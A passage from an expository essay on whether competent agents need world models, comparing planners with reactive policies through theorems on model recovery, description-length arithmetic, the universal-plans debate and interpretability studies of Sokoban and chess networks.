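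This rules out policies that use only the current observation, but a reactive policy can have a memory. The robot could store one bit recording which building it is in and use it to look up which way to turn. Yamin and colleagues say that telling environments apart does not require a model of how they work. They can recover the local transition probabilities only if the memory also contains enough to predict the value of each action for a varied set of additional goals. So good performance across environments can require more memory without requiring forecasts, and the case for a world model again depends on a wide range of goals.

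### When the environment changes

The argument for reactive policies refers to a *causal* model, which can mean more than a list of transition probabilities. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment, rather than with new goals. They measured performance by regret, the gap between the expected utility of the agent's choice and that of the best choice.

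Suppose the coffee robot decides each morning whether to brew extra coffee, and has learned that people drink more when the umbrella stand is full. One day the office manager fills the stand with free umbrellas. A robot that relies on the correlation will brew too much. To choose well, it has to distinguish whether the stand is full because of rain or because the manager filled it, which means knowing that umbrellas don't themselves make people want coffee.

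Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely tuned cases, if an agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of such changes, its choices determine the whole causal structure behind its utility, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the agent has some regret, its choices still determine an approximate structure, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find choices with low regret. Their method resembles the bets on the kitchen door, since it varies the mix of changes to find the point where the agent's decision flips.

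These theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the relevant part of the environment, such as how much coffee to brew, since brewing more doesn't change how much people want. They leave out ordinary navigation, where walking down a corridor changes where the robot is, and most other tasks that call for planning. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

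Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two features of the office always change in the same step, the transition probabilities may not show which caused the other. A planner can still choose well without knowing this, as long as the office keeps working as before.

A planner in a stable environment needs to model only the effects of its own actions, so the premise that planning requires an accurate causal model is too strong if it means a full account of what causes what. A reactive policy that keeps performing well through many kinds of change may need that full account. The reactive policy could therefore need the more complex causal model, depending on what each system has to handle.

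### Who pays for the model

For sufficiently general agents, the planner's model is no longer a special cost. The recovery method is a fixed program that takes a policy and returns a model. Anyone who has the policy and this program can produce the model, so the policy's shortest description can't be much shorter than the model's:

K(P̂) ≤ K(π) + c

Richens and colleagues don't state the inequality K(π) ≥ K(P̂) − c, but it follows from their algorithm. K is Kolmogorov complexity, π is the policy, P̂ is the recovered set of transition probabilities, and c is the length of the recovery method plus whatever it needs to list the states and actions. A general reactive policy therefore cannot save bits by leaving the model out. But the inequality only sets a minimum length for the policy, which could be far longer than the model.

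The original argument still holds for narrow tasks. On the route from A to D, Agent 1 can follow its three stored responses forever without containing any information about where a wrong turn at B would lead. Like Agent 1, a thermostat and a robot with a single delivery round fall outside the theorem.

It is harder to argue that a general agent could have changing goals and no world model. Theorem 1 applies to agents that accept many different goals and act according to whichever is active. A robot that heads for the coffee machine by day and the lost-property office after dark has only two goals, far too few for the theorem. But if a reactive policy had to succeed at a wide range of deep goals from any starting point, that variety would itself require the policy to contain a model.

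The theorem doesn't support people who expect planners either. Richens and colleagues stress that it shows the policy contains a model, not that the policy uses the model to plan. A reactive policy could also contain a world model. For example, the robot could act from an enormous table that lists the right action for every combination of goal and history. Someone could work out from the table how often the kitchen door sticks, but the robot would only look up its next move.

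The theorem also assumes competence at every goal, which is unrealistic at great depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that never randomises and acts only on its current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at unlimited depth. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best possible agent to complete each sub-goal is only about 5 per cent as likely to complete all of 300 sub-goals.

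Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well at goals that depend only on the kitchen door, its choices reveal how the door behaves, even if it is hopeless elsewhere. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the number of attempts at the transition. With fifty attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, this comes to about 0.02, compared with 0.07 from Theorem 1 for the same number of attempts. The procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar world but can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

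Both planners and reactive policies can probably get by with partial models. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks that depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in or submitting an order form. An agent can be wrong about pages it never visits and still succeed. The model that competence requires may therefore be much smaller than a model of the whole environment, which would make both planners and general reactive policies simpler.

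### How much accuracy a longer horizon needs

The reactive side also claims that a planner's model becomes more complex as its goals become more distant. Theorem 1 allows a rough estimate of this increase, although Richens and colleagues don't make one. The error falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the depth, so doubling the depth divides the error by √2. Storing a number with an error √2 times smaller takes log₂ √2 = 0.5 extra bits, so each doubling adds about half a bit per transition probability, as long as the set of states stays the same.

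The test environment had 20 × 5 = 100 combinations of state and action, each with up to five outcomes. The five probabilities must add up to one, so there are at most 400 independent numbers to store. Increasing the depth from 50 to 500 takes 3.3 doublings and adds about 1.7 bits to each number, for a total of about 660 bits (roughly 83 bytes).

The faster rates in the 2026 papers imply more growth. If the error falls as 1/n, each doubling of n adds a full bit, and the total rises to about 1,330 bits. An error of log n / n gives a slightly lower total. The formula from Lu and colleagues also has a term that doesn't shrink with n, so for a fixed failure rate the required accuracy eventually stops rising. All these results give minimum accuracies, so a particular planner might need more. But the growth is logarithmic in every case, as in the earlier estimate for a chain of independent forecasts.

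Adding states enlarges the model more than adding depth does. Four bits are enough to store a probability to within about 0.03, the largest error allowed at depth 500. Doubling the number of states from 20 to 40, with five outcomes per action as before, adds 400 numbers, or about 1,600 bits, while doubling the depth adds about 200 bits. Long tasks in the real world usually involve more states, as with the robot that had to keep the office supplied with coffee for ten years, but then most of the model's growth comes from the extra states.

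In practice, a planner can sometimes do well at longer tasks with a less accurate model. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how a compressed version of a video image will change after each action, and tested it in TwoRoom, an environment of two rooms joined by a single door. To plan, the system tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal, and repeats the search around those.

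Singh compared three trained versions of the model. Their one-step errors are measured relative to the error of a forecast that nothing will move, so an error of 1 means the model does no better than that forecast. The goal in the short task was a position from 25 video frames later in a recorded run, and the goal in the long task was from 100 frames later.

| Version | One-step error | Short goals reached | Long goals reached in 50 steps | Long goals reached in 150 steps |
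|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | not applicable | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models did better on short goals, but the least accurate of the three did by far the best on long goals. With 50 steps, agents using the other two models finished farther from the goal on average than an agent that moved at random, because they tended to overshoot. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the search to choose more extreme actions, but did not test this.

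The evidence comes from only three models in one simple environment, each trained once and tested fifty times per task. The least accurate model also saw only one frame at a time while the others saw three, so accuracy may not explain the gap on long goals. That gap is too large to be due to the choice of episodes, but retraining the models might make it disappear.

These results don't contradict Theorem 1, which implies that competence at enough goals requires accurate information. The theorem doesn't imply that accurate information is sufficient for competence, since a planner can have a good model and search it badly. The theorem also allows the least accurate model to be inaccurate, because Singh tested it on only one sort of goal.

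The planner also didn't have to forecast the whole journey. Each plan covered 25 steps, after which the system observed its surroundings again and made a new plan, so it could plan six times in 150 steps. This is close to Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model, because new observations correct errors that a longer forecast would have carried forward. A planner that can observe again before its errors add up may reach a distant goal with a model that is accurate enough only for short forecasts.

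## Which is shorter, the policy or the model plus the planner

Even if every competent agent needs a world model, agents can differ in what else they store. A planner adds a goal and a search procedure, while a reactive policy adds whatever it needs to turn each observation into an action. Which of the two is shorter depends on the task and on how one measures length.

### The planner as a description of its own policy

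"Do what the planner would do" is a complete specification of a policy, so

K(policy) ≤ K(model) + K(goal) + K(planning procedure) + c.

K is again Kolmogorov complexity, and c is the length of the instructions that join the three parts together.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom use essentially this construction in a proof. They take a program that finds shortest plans, make it output only the first action of each plan, and run it again after every step. The program receives the model and the goal as inputs, so the same program works for every problem and its length is constant. It has to find *shortest* plans so that the remaining plan is one step shorter after each action. They give an example of a planner whose plans all work but are sometimes longer than necessary, and which flips the same switch on and off forever if it replans after every step.

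The inequality means that the policy can never be much longer than the planner, but it doesn't imply that a short reactive program exists. K(policy) is the length of the shortest program of *any* kind that produces the behaviour, and that program may be the planner itself.

For the general agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, the policy also can't be much shorter than the model that can be recovered from it. If planning with that model reproduces the agent's choices, K(policy) lies between the length of the model and the length of the model plus the planner, give or take a constant. We can then infer little from the policy's length about how the agent computes its choices.

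If a planner and a table of reactions always choose the same actions as each other, they have the same policy, so a simplicity prior over behaviours can't favour either one. Only a prior over programs, circuits or networks can separate them, because it gives each implementation its own weight.

### Arrows or a map

Suppose a robot in a maze of 20 by 20 squares must take a shortest route to its goal from wherever it starts. It always knows which square it is on.

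The reactive version stores an arrow for each of the 400 squares. Each arrow points in one of four directions, which takes 2 bits, so the arrows for one goal take 400 × 2 = 800 bits. A second goal needs its own set of arrows, which takes another 800 bits.

The planner stores a map of the maze, using one bit for each pair of adjacent squares to record whether there is a wall between them. The maze has 20 × 19 = 380 horizontal pairs and another 380 vertical pairs, so the map takes 760 bits. Naming one of the 400 squares as the goal takes 9 bits. The length of the search procedure depends on the programming language, so this example assumes 500 bits, about as much as 60 characters of plain text. The table also shows a planner whose search procedure takes 5,000 bits.

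| Number of goals | Stored arrows | Map and 500-bit planner | Map and 5,000-bit planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,269 | 5,769 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,278 | 5,778 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 1,332 | 5,832 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 1,710 | 6,210 |

With one goal, the arrows are 469 bits shorter than the map and the 500-bit planner together, so a simplicity prior over these two programs favours the reactive robot by 2^469 to 1. With two goals, the map and planner are 322 bits shorter than the arrows, and the prior favours the planning robot by 2^322 to 1. A longer planner only raises the number of goals needed for this change. Even if the planner took 5,000 bits, it and the map would be shorter than the arrows from the eighth goal onwards.

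These figures rest on several coding assumptions:

- Both programs get the size of the maze, the reading of sensors and the control of the wheels for free, and looking up an arrow costs nothing.
- The walls follow no pattern. If every row of the maze were the same, both the map and the arrows would compress well.
- The robot may start on any square. If it always starts at the entrance and each route takes 60 moves, it can store each route as a list of moves in 120 bits. The 500-bit planner then becomes shorter only at the twelfth goal.
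- The reactive robot stores a separate, uncompressed list for each goal.

The last assumption is the most questionable. Suppose the maze has no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two squares. The maze then has 399 openings between squares, and each of the 399 arrows that lead to the goal passes through a different one, so a list of arrows for one goal is a complete map. To change the goal, the robot only has to reverse the arrows on the route between the old goal and the new one. It could store one list, 9 bits for the second goal and a rule for reversing arrows. If that rule takes less than 469 bits, this design is shorter than the map plus the 500-bit planner.

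It is hard to say whether this robot is reactive. When its goal changes, it traces a route through stored information, which is a simple form of planning. After that, it only looks up arrows. In a maze with loops, one list of arrows is an incomplete map because it leaves out openings that the chosen routes don't use.

### When the maze is in view

Now suppose the robot sees the whole floor plan at every step, as the network does in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example. The planner can read the walls from its input, so it no longer stores the 760 bits. It needs 509 bits, 500 for the search procedure and 9 for the goal, which is less than the 800 bits of arrows even for one maze and one goal.

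Each additional maze adds nothing to the planner's length, while the reactive robot's program needs another 800 bits and some way to recognise which maze the robot is in. A planner with a 5,000-bit search procedure becomes shorter than the reactive program at the seventh maze. No robot could store a separate list for each of the 2^760 possible arrangements of walls.

But a reactive policy can also be a single rule instead of a list of arrows. "Keep your right hand on the wall until you reach the goal" works in every maze without loops. The robot needs to remember only which way it is facing, and it never forecasts anything. At worst, the robot passes through each of the 399 openings twice, or 798 moves. The rule is probably shorter than any search procedure, and it works without a view of the whole maze.

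The wall-follower usually takes a longer route than necessary. It may still be the simplest program that earns full reward if training rewards reaching the goal by any route. But if training rewards only the shortest route, the wall-follower fails in most mazes, and the choice is again between a planner and a very long table. How strict the reward is can therefore matter as much as how many goals or mazes the training includes.

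### A simple world with a complicated policy

In the maze, the table grew with the number of goals or mazes. But *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) describes an environment with one goal and very simple rules where the best policy is still extremely complicated by the paper's measure.

One way to measure a function's complexity is to count its linear pieces, the straight segments in its graph. This suits common neural networks, which compute functions made of such segments. If the input is a single number, a network with one hidden layer of d neurons can produce at most d + 1 pieces.

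The state s of their environment is a number from 0 up to 1, and the agent has two actions:

- Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part.
- Action 1 does the same but also adds 2^(-H), again dropping any whole-number part.

H is the effective horizon, the number of steps after which rewards count for little. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the state s is at least one half, and a small penalty whenever it chooses action 1. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current state with at most three pieces, however large H is.

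When s is written in binary, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward depends on whether the first digit is 1. Adding 2^(-H) changes the digit in place H, so action 1 lets the agent turn a 0 into a 1 and earn a reward several steps later, when that 1 reaches the front.

Take H = 4 and s = 0.6875, which is 0.10110 in binary. The fifth digit is 0. Action 0 would move that 0 to the fourth place. Action 1 gives 2 × 0.6875 − 1 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, or 0.0111 in binary, which has a 1 in the fourth place. After three more doublings, that 1 is in the first place.

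Dong and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the state s is 0. That digit alternates as s goes from 0 to 1, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about 2.1 million for H = 20.

Dong and colleagues also prove that even a piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the best possible reward, rather than all of it, needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore can't reach that level unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in H.

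Planning removes most of this complexity. If the agent uses the dynamics to look k steps ahead and a learned function to estimate the reward after that, a function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for optimal behaviour. With H = 20 and k = 10, that is 2,048 pieces instead of 2.1 million. In general, planning k steps ahead reduces the number of pieces by a factor of about 2^k. But if the planner tries every sequence of actions, its computing time grows by the same factor, so a planner looking ten steps ahead must compare 1,024 sequences at every move.

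### How common the gap is

Dong and colleagues designed this environment to make the policy complicated, so they also generated environments at random. Of 1,000 environments with a ten-step horizon and dynamics of at most four pieces, 8.6 per cent had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they generated dynamics with more fluctuation, to make the effect more likely, 68.7 per cent had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. The gap therefore also arises in randomly generated environments, but without the added fluctuation it was large in only a minority of them.

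They then trained agents in one of the random environments, whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. A standard method without planning failed to get close to the best reward, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training runs. Agents that used learned dynamics to look only three steps ahead came close.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited ability to represent the answer. That is plausible for the function this method learns, which predicts each action's total future reward and has about 40,000 pieces in its exact form. But the policy itself has only 765 pieces, and a network with under a thousand hidden neurons could represent it. Part of the failure may therefore be that training doesn't find the right policy.

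The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Looking four steps ahead considerably improved control of a simulated humanoid robot but helped little in simpler simulations. In several other robotics tasks, networks without a planner eventually matched the best known performance, and adding a planner then gave no improvement. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they found no realistic environment in which a large enough network couldn't represent what it needed.

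They also note in a footnote that the policy can be shorter than the model plus the planner, because some parts of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the other parts. The coffee robot's office might contain a fish tank, and a full model of the office would have to include the movements of every fish. A reactive policy can ignore the tank, but so can a planner whose model covers only what affects deliveries. The footnote is therefore a stronger argument against planners with complete models than against planners in general.

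### The same policy by other measures

The policy with 2.1 million pieces only reads one binary digit and chooses the action with the opposite number. A programmer could write it in one short line. Specifying which digit to read takes about log₂ H bits, so the program gets only slightly longer as the horizon H grows. A planner for the same environment needs the dynamics, the reward and a search procedure.

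The reactive policy is simpler when measured by program length, but the planner is simpler by a factor of up to about a million when measured by the width of a network with one hidden layer. If the state arrives as separate binary digits, the reactive policy needs only a single NOT gate, an electronic component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

A deeper network would also reduce the gap. A network with H layers of d neurons each can in theory have up to (d + 1)^H pieces, or about 3.5 billion for twenty layers of two neurons. Dong and colleagues tried a deep design that imitates repeated steps of planning, but found it hard to train even in a toy environment.

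Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, object that counting linear pieces is not a rigorous measure and doesn't extend to more general functions. They instead count logic gates in circuits of fixed depth. In their introductory example, the state is a row of n switches, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all the switches are off. A small, shallow circuit can compute each action's effect. But the agent can reach the reward only if the number of switches that are on is even, and no small circuit of fixed depth can compute whether that number is even when the row is long.

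In this example, the *value function*, which gives the total reward available from each state, is complicated. The policy can stay simple, because the agent only has to pick two switches that are on and turn them off. If an odd number of switches are on, the agent can't get the reward, so every action is equally good. The example is therefore a reason to expect models to be simpler than value functions, but not to expect planners to be simpler than reactive policies.

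In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) compare models with policies in environments built around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A small, shallow circuit can represent the rules of such an environment, but finding the best action is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also describe environments in which both the model and the best policy have small, shallow circuits, so the gap between model and policy exists only in some tasks.

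A planner has to solve the same hard problem. It can do this with a short program that tries every combination of values, but thirty values allow about a billion combinations. A reactive policy can avoid this search only if its stored responses contain the answers, and for the hardest problems those responses may take enormous space.

### A longer horizon allows more policies

According to the argument for reactive policies, planning becomes more complex as the goal gets more distant. A longer horizon requires a more accurate model, but the extra accuracy adds only a few bits to each number in the model. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) identify a different kind of complexity that can grow much more.

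They fix the states, the actions and the reward for each action, but leave open where each action leads. Then they count the policies that would be optimal in at least one possible world. The horizon depends on a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 0.99 rewards about a hundred steps away still matter.

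At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal if no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward. The agent takes whatever pays most now, and it makes no difference where that leads. As γ rises, the set of possibly optimal policies never loses a member. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least

|A|^(|S|−2) policies,

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided the best available reward isn't the same in every state. There are |A|^|S| policies altogether. With four actions and 400 states, as in the maze, picking one of the possibly optimal policies takes at least 796 of the 800 bits needed to pick any policy at all.

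The set becomes so large because, as the proof shows, one can invent a world to fit almost any list of actions. In that world, the listed action always leads to the most rewarding state, where the agent can stay forever, and every other action leads permanently to a worse one. A sufficiently far-sighted agent there will follow the list exactly.

This makes it easier to overfit, which means fitting the accidents of a limited set of data. Jiang and colleagues studied planners that estimate their model from experience, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss from planning with discount factor γ is at most

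(γ₀ − γ)R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n)).

Here γ₀ is the task's true discount factor, R is the largest reward, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal. The term before the plus sign is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks as γ approaches γ₀. The term after it is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

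The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon. For ten states, two actions, twenty observations of each action, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the worst possible loss at γ = 0.9. The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and gave planners between 5 and 50 short runs of random experience. The planners often did better in the true environment when they planned with a shorter horizon than the one used to judge them. The best horizon grew as the planners got more data.

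This partly supports the argument for reactive policies, since a long horizon can handicap a learner with little experience. But performance was also poor when the horizon was too short, so the best remedy was to keep planning over a shorter horizon. The number of possible policies also doesn't depend on how an agent computes its actions. Training still has to select a reactive policy that is optimal over a long horizon from the same large set.

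If the model is accurate, overfitting is no longer a problem, and the main reason to use a short horizon is to save computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines this case and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much a planner loses by using a short horizon.

### The dispute over universal plans

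Robotics researchers argued about the size of complete reaction tables long before the current debate about trained networks. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner prepare a reaction to every situation the robot might meet. He called this set of reactions a *universal plan*. Unlike an ordinary plan, which commits the robot to one course of events, a universal plan would still work if a baby wandered in and knocked over the blocks the robot was stacking. Schoppers claimed that such a plan "compactly represents every classical plan".

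Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, doubted that it could be compact. He imagined a robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors and a actions, each of which it can switch on or off. There are 2^n possible situations and (2^a)^(2^n) possible universal plans. By contrast, there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits with g gates. Each gate is one of 16 types and has two inputs, and each input and each action takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

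With a single action, the two counts become equal at about 63 gates for ten sensors, 31,000 for twenty and 20 million for thirty. The number of gates required nearly doubles with each extra sensor. Ginsberg concluded that a robot can't prepare for everything and has to do some of its thinking when the situation arises, but he allowed that storing reactions to all reasonably likely situations might be practical.

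He also noticed that his own argument appears to show that planning is impossible, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates and the same count applies to it. He replied that people do work out what to do, that a machine could presumably copy their methods, and that this depends on the environment behaving predictably.

But predictability also helps the case for reactive policies. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the count applies to *arbitrary* functions, and that the same reasoning would show vision to be impossible because images contain so many pixels. Useful reactions have structure that a circuit can exploit.

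The maze illustrates how rare useful policies are. There are 2^800 possible lists of arrows. A planner that breaks ties in a fixed way produces one list for each combination of map and goal, and there are fewer than 2^769 combinations. So across all maps and goals, the planner would produce fewer than one in two billion of the possible lists. Ginsberg's estimate describes a typical list, in which most arrows point nowhere useful.

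Ginsberg gave a test case in which a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements of the blocks, and a table would need an action for each. Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version of the problem. It copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements.

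Blockhead has a visual system and a central circuit of 152 gates. The visual system keeps a few markers on points in the scene and can move them, for example one block up or onto a block with a certain letter. Blockhead first puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. It then looks for another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and moves its marker one block up the original stack. It repeats this until it reaches the top.

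Blockhead has no world model and never predicts the result of a move. It also doesn't have to distinguish most of the arrangements, because it doesn't matter which blocks are on top of the one it has to reach. A reactive policy, in the sense used here, can have a memory. Chapman, however, objected when people called a related system, Pengi, reactive, because its visual system stores information between steps.

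The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which Chapman simplified by giving it direct access to the program's data about the blocks. Ginsberg had already objected similarly to another researcher's solution to the fruitcake problem, which relied on sensors designed for that problem. A universal plan can be as small as one likes if a sensor reports "You should take action 1 now". Chapman replied in effect that his visual operations were general, and that people probably have most of them too. Even so, a fair comparison with a planner would have to count the perception each system uses.

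Schoppers defended universal plans as a trade of storage space for speed, and thought the speed was worth some extra space (*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, 1989). He later defended them by calculating how fast they grow (*Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, 1994). A world with N blocks has roughly N^N states, but his universal plans for it grew only in proportion to N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N^3 is 729.

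The difference comes from variables. A table without them needs separate entries for moving block A off block B, block C off block D, and so on. The rule "remove whatever is on top of the block you need" uses variables to cover all these cases. Reactions can therefore share structure much as plans do, so a reactive policy can be compressed without becoming a planner.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) thought all three researchers could agree to distinguish plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. A robot using the second kind could look up actions in familiar situations and plan in unfamiliar ones, so its description would include both a table and a planner.

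Jonsson and Backstrom later settled part of the dispute. They proved that for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be both small and fast and still reach the goal whenever that is possible. A plan counts as small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, which implies that P ≠ NP. The result holds even for quite restricted problems and for any encoding, including one that uses Schoppers's variables.

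A universal plan is easy to build if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. A complete table arranged as a decision tree is fast but can be exponentially large, while a planner that outputs only the first action of its plan is small but can be very slow. Jonsson and Backstrom count both as universal plans because they define a universal plan by the action it gives in each state, not by how it arrives at that action.

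This dilemma doesn't arise in many practical problems. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that if a program can find shortest plans in polynomial time, a small and fast universal plan exists. A program can find the shortest route through a maze in polynomial time, and the universal plan that their construction gives for this problem is itself a planner.

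## What trained networks have been found to do

Since a planner and a table of stored moves can behave identically, researchers have to look inside a network to find out which kind training has produced. They mostly use probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small model that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activity. If the behaviour changes to match, the information helped to produce it.

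### A Sokoban network that plans

Some of the strongest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that plays the game well. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in world model or search procedure, but it has a memory and processes each position several times before it moves. It also solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move. This behaviour looks like planning, though complicated learned heuristics might produce the same effect.

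Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They trained a DRC network on levels with an 8 by 8 grid, four boxes and four targets. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had 160 parameters, so it could do little planning of its own. Probes given the board instead of the network's activity did much worse.

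The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, a direct but blocked route appeared first, and then a longer route that worked replaced it.

To test whether these routes affected play, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its activity to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to put an arrow on the first square of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

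| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random change | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the first square of the detour, and the network filled in the rest. That would be surprising if the network stored a separate reaction to each board position.

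In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a similar network with 1.29 million parameters. They used difficult standard levels and tried to redirect boxes at any point in the plan, succeeding in 49 per cent of cases. Some of the failed redirections would have pushed a box into an obvious trap. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without such a trap, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. Changing the agent's own planned movements worked only 7 per cent of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of what will happen to the boxes.

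This plan extends many steps ahead. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves fifty steps before they happened, and the median training level takes only thirty steps to solve.

### Pacing, and what happens during it

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a four-step circle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such circles on levels of medium difficulty. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60 per cent faster during the circle than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

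Training therefore rewarded a behaviour whose only apparent use is to allow more computation. Each extra step gives the network nine more layers of processing, because it runs its three layers three times. This loosens the limit that a fixed number of layers places on planning, but does not remove it. With a new output stage that could handle boards of any size, the network solved some puzzles much larger than those in its training. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however long it waited.

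It's less clear whether the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They found no sign that the network represents the value of a plan. The thinking time a level needed also didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would have examined. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network keeps improving a plan using heuristics and does not search in this sense.

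In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe part of the mechanism. They found that certain parts of the network's memory store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The connections between these parts encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a transition model. These connections extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and negative values mark the obstacles. So the network learned part of a model without having one built in, much as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest for a more general agent.

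This mechanism also makes the distinction between planning and heuristics less sharp. "Extend the route by one square unless there is a wall" is a local rule, but applying it repeatedly produces a plan fifty steps long. Planning in this network seems to consist of heuristics applied to an imagined future instead of the present board.

The Sokoban results fit the prediction that varied tasks with a common structure favour planning, since Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 900,000 levels that all follow the same rules. But neither team trained the same network on only a few levels for comparison, so variety may not be the cause. The network's design may also have helped it learn to plan, because its memory is a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown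 whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Chess, arithmetic and street maps

Most of the evidence before the Sokoban results came from studies published in 2024, and it was mixed. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examined the network behind the chess program Leela without its usual search procedure. In positions with a single clear best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Interventions showed that the network's activity on the squares of future moves affected its choice of the current move. Bush and colleagues point out that this is evidence of look-ahead but not of a wider capacity to plan.

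In the same year, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues published *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each move. The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people online, without searching during play.

This result supports reactive policies less strongly than it seems to, because Stockfish does search, so the training data contained the results of an enormous amount of planning. The coffee robot is similar, since its engineer ran a route-finder overnight and stored the answers. The network could also be looking ahead internally, even without an external search procedure. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's network, which also plays without external search.

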